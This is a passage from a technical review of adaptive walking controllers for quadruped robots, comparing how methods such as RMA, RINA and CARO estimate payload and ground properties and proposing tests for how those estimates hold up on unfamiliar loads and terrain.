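Here y is the difference between the actual joint torques and those the controller expected. The method updates M 100 times a second and leaves the network unchanged. During training, a second network learns to identify the payload from Ψ(x), and the loss penalises Ψ when that second network succeeds. This pushes payload information into M, so M plays a similar role to RMA's latent.

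The training data came from 12 minutes of walking with loads of 0, 2.3 and 4.5 kilograms near the robot's centre of mass, plus 1.5 kilograms of mounting hardware. The tests used 2.3 and 3.4 kilograms mounted up to 9 centimetres forward or 4 centimetres to the left. Youngquist and Zhang call these payloads out-of-distribution, but only their positions are unfamiliar, because their masses are within the training range. The table shows averages of the reported errors in linear velocity on indoor concrete.

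| Load | Conventional controller | Network that predicts the correction directly | RINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.108 m/s | 0.125 m/s | 0.098 m/s |
| Off-centre | 0.124 m/s | 0.131 m/s | 0.101 m/s |

RINA's error hardly rises when the load moves off-centre. On grass, dirt and gravel, its average error was 0.079 metres per second, compared with 0.114 for the conventional controller and 0.105 for the directly predicting network. The other two also sometimes failed to complete the tests. All three failed with 4.5 kilograms off-centre, so the comparison excludes that load.

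Youngquist and Zhang didn't compare the mixing coefficients with the load's true mass or position, and the coefficients may not identify either. Five time steps give five equations per joint for 16 coefficients, so many different matrices fit the same torques equally well. The method smooths successive updates, which may favour some of these matrices, but not necessarily those that correspond to the load.

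Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, instead give a learned walking policy a torque mismatch that they compute from a physical model:

r = M_f q̈ + h_f − τ_cmd

M_f and h_f describe the legs' inertia and the other forces on them as if the trunk were fixed, and τ_cmd is the commanded torque. The residual r combines ground forces, external forces, motor errors and model errors, and the method doesn't separate them. Because r is computed from a formula, it doesn't saturate at the heaviest training load, though the policy that takes it as input still might.

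Yang and colleagues trained controllers on flat ground with −1 to 3 kilograms of added mass, then tested them with heavier payloads on slopes, stepping stones and waves. They report that their method walked more robustly than history-based adaptation. The tests change payload and terrain together and measure only how well the robot walks, so they can't show whether a history encoder misjudged the load, the ground or both.

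### Can the latent reveal that conditions are unfamiliar?

A robot could slow down or ask for help if it recognised that its estimates were unreliable. One approach is to store the latents from training and measure how far the current one lies from its nearest neighbour:

δ(ẑ) = min_i ‖ẑ − ẑ_i‖

*Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) uses such a score for robot arms. When the arm's latents are further than a set threshold from those of expert demonstrations, the method adjusts the planned actions to bring the predicted future latents closer.

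The closest result for walking robots is in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026). It compares the paths that latents follow during normal walking with their paths in an unfamiliar situation where a policy trained by simple imitation performs poorly. The proposed training method keeps the direction of change in the latent more consistent, which the paper argues makes unfamiliar conditions easier to detect reliably. However, these are imitation policies with no encoder trained to match privileged information. A search found no detector with measured error rates for an RMA-type encoder.

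A distance score also misses unfamiliar terrain that the encoder maps to a familiar latent. If foam gets the latent of a familiar heavy load, for example, the distance is close to zero. Comparing the predicted next sensor reading with the actual one could help, since the two may differ on foam even when the latent looks normal. Either detector would need more than a single threshold. If 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold and the controller runs at 50 steps per second, the robot gets a false alarm every two seconds on average.

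### The same error, two very different scores

R-squared is a poor measure of how well a probe works outside its training range, because it depends on the spread of the test values. Suppose a payload probe has a mean squared error of 1 kg², so its typical error is 1 kilogram. Loads uniform over 0 to 6 kilograms have a variance of 3 kg², and loads uniform over 6 to 8 kilograms have a variance of 1/3 kg². The scores are

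R² = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 for 0 to 6 kg

R² = 1 − 1/(1/3) = −2 for 6 to 8 kg

The second score looks like a collapse, although the estimates are exactly as accurate as before.

A probe can get a respectable R-squared over a wide test range even if it fails on part of that range. For example, a probe might be perfect up to 6 kilograms and read 6 for everything heavier. On loads distributed uniformly from 0 to 12 kilograms, its mean squared error is 6 kg² and the variance of the loads is 12 kg², so its R-squared is 0.5. But the probe can't distinguish 7 kilograms from 12, and its root-mean-square error on loads above 6 kilograms is about 3.5 kilograms.

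Researchers should therefore report errors in kilograms, newtons or centimetres, separately for each part of the range. The average signed error is also useful. For this probe, it would be −1 kilogram at a load of 7 kilograms and −6 at 12, which shows the saturation.

### Shifting one property at a time

To test a controller like RMA's, researchers could first fit a probe to predict payload from the estimated latent under training conditions. They would then freeze the probe and the controller, and raise the payload in steps from 6 to 12 kilograms while drawing everything else from the training ranges. At each load, they would record the probe's error in kilograms, the distance between the estimated and privileged latents relative to the latent's normal variation, and how well the robot walks.

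If the frozen probe fails, researchers can fit a new one to the heavier loads and test it on separate episodes. The new probe must be fitted to a range of loads, because with a single load it could learn to output a constant. Fitting a larger network to the raw history shows whether the information about load was available.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Network on raw history | Likely explanation |
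|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The encoder extrapolates |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate | The latent still distinguishes the loads, but the old probe misreads it |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | The encoder has saturated or merged different loads |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The motion may not reveal the load |

If the old probe decodes the new latents incorrectly, the robot's walking may also be affected. The policy learned from the same familiar latents as the probe, so it could respond incorrectly to the new ones too.

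The latent error is hard to interpret at a payload of 12 kilograms because the privileged encoder wasn't trained with that load either. Its output is an extrapolation, so matching it isn't necessarily desirable. Researchers can test whether matching it would help by running the robot with the privileged latent. If the robot falls with that latent as well as with the history encoder's, the cause may be the policy or the strength of the motors, and a better history encoder might not help.

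The other kinds of shift need small changes to this test:

| Shift | What to change | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | Leave heavy loads on slippery floors out of training, then test them | Larger errors than in a controller trained on all combinations |
| Property never varied | Make the simulated ground soft, with the payload fixed at 3 kg | A payload estimate that moves away from 3 kg |
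| Gait or command | Command sideways walking, with the physics unchanged | A latent that changes although the load and floor haven't |

The gait test is clearest for payload and friction, because their true values stay the same. If the privileged information includes terrain height, that height would still vary with the robot's position, so the test is best run on flat ground.

Existing studies have done much of the work needed to answer this question. In their supplement, Kumar and colleagues varied payload, terrain height and friction one at a time, with 100 trials per setting for each of three trained policies. They measured success, time to fall and reward, but did not evaluate the latent. Li and colleagues' Go2 study also tested walking with trunk masses beyond those in its recordings, but it gives the overall estimation error only for the recordings. Saving the estimates during the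 walking tests would have shown whether accuracy and performance decline together.

### What is the true value on a real floor?

Researchers could run the payload test on a real robot without much difficulty because a scale gives the payload's true mass, but friction is harder to measure. Lee and colleagues walked ANYmal across a wet whiteboard and plotted the decoded friction coefficient. It fell when the first foot slipped, stayed low during the crossing and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The student's memory is also two seconds long, so the estimate may have stayed low until the last slip was no longer in memory. The response was sensible, but without a measured coefficient for the whiteboard, there is no way to tell whether the decoded value was accurate. The oil trial with RMA has the same limitation.

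Foam also makes terrain height ambiguous. If a foot sinks 3 centimetres, the height could mean that of the surface before or after contact. RMA's privileged height is rounded to the nearest 10 centimetres, so it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Friction is similarly ambiguous on mud, which has no single friction coefficient.

One way around this is to predict what happens between the foot and the ground instead of a property of the ground. In *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026) predict five outcomes from camera images: how far the feet slip, the average force pressing them into the ground, a traction index, the energy used in walking, and how quickly the load builds up at touchdown. They weight each outcome by how reliably the robot can measure it, and they test the method on three unfamiliar terrains.

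Probes could be trained to predict the same outcomes from a latent. These outcomes can be measured on mud as well as concrete, but they also depend on the gait, since a robot that steps carefully slips less on the same floor. Ideally, the measurements would come from an external camera or force plate, because an error in the robot's own joint sensors can affect both the latent and the value used to check it.
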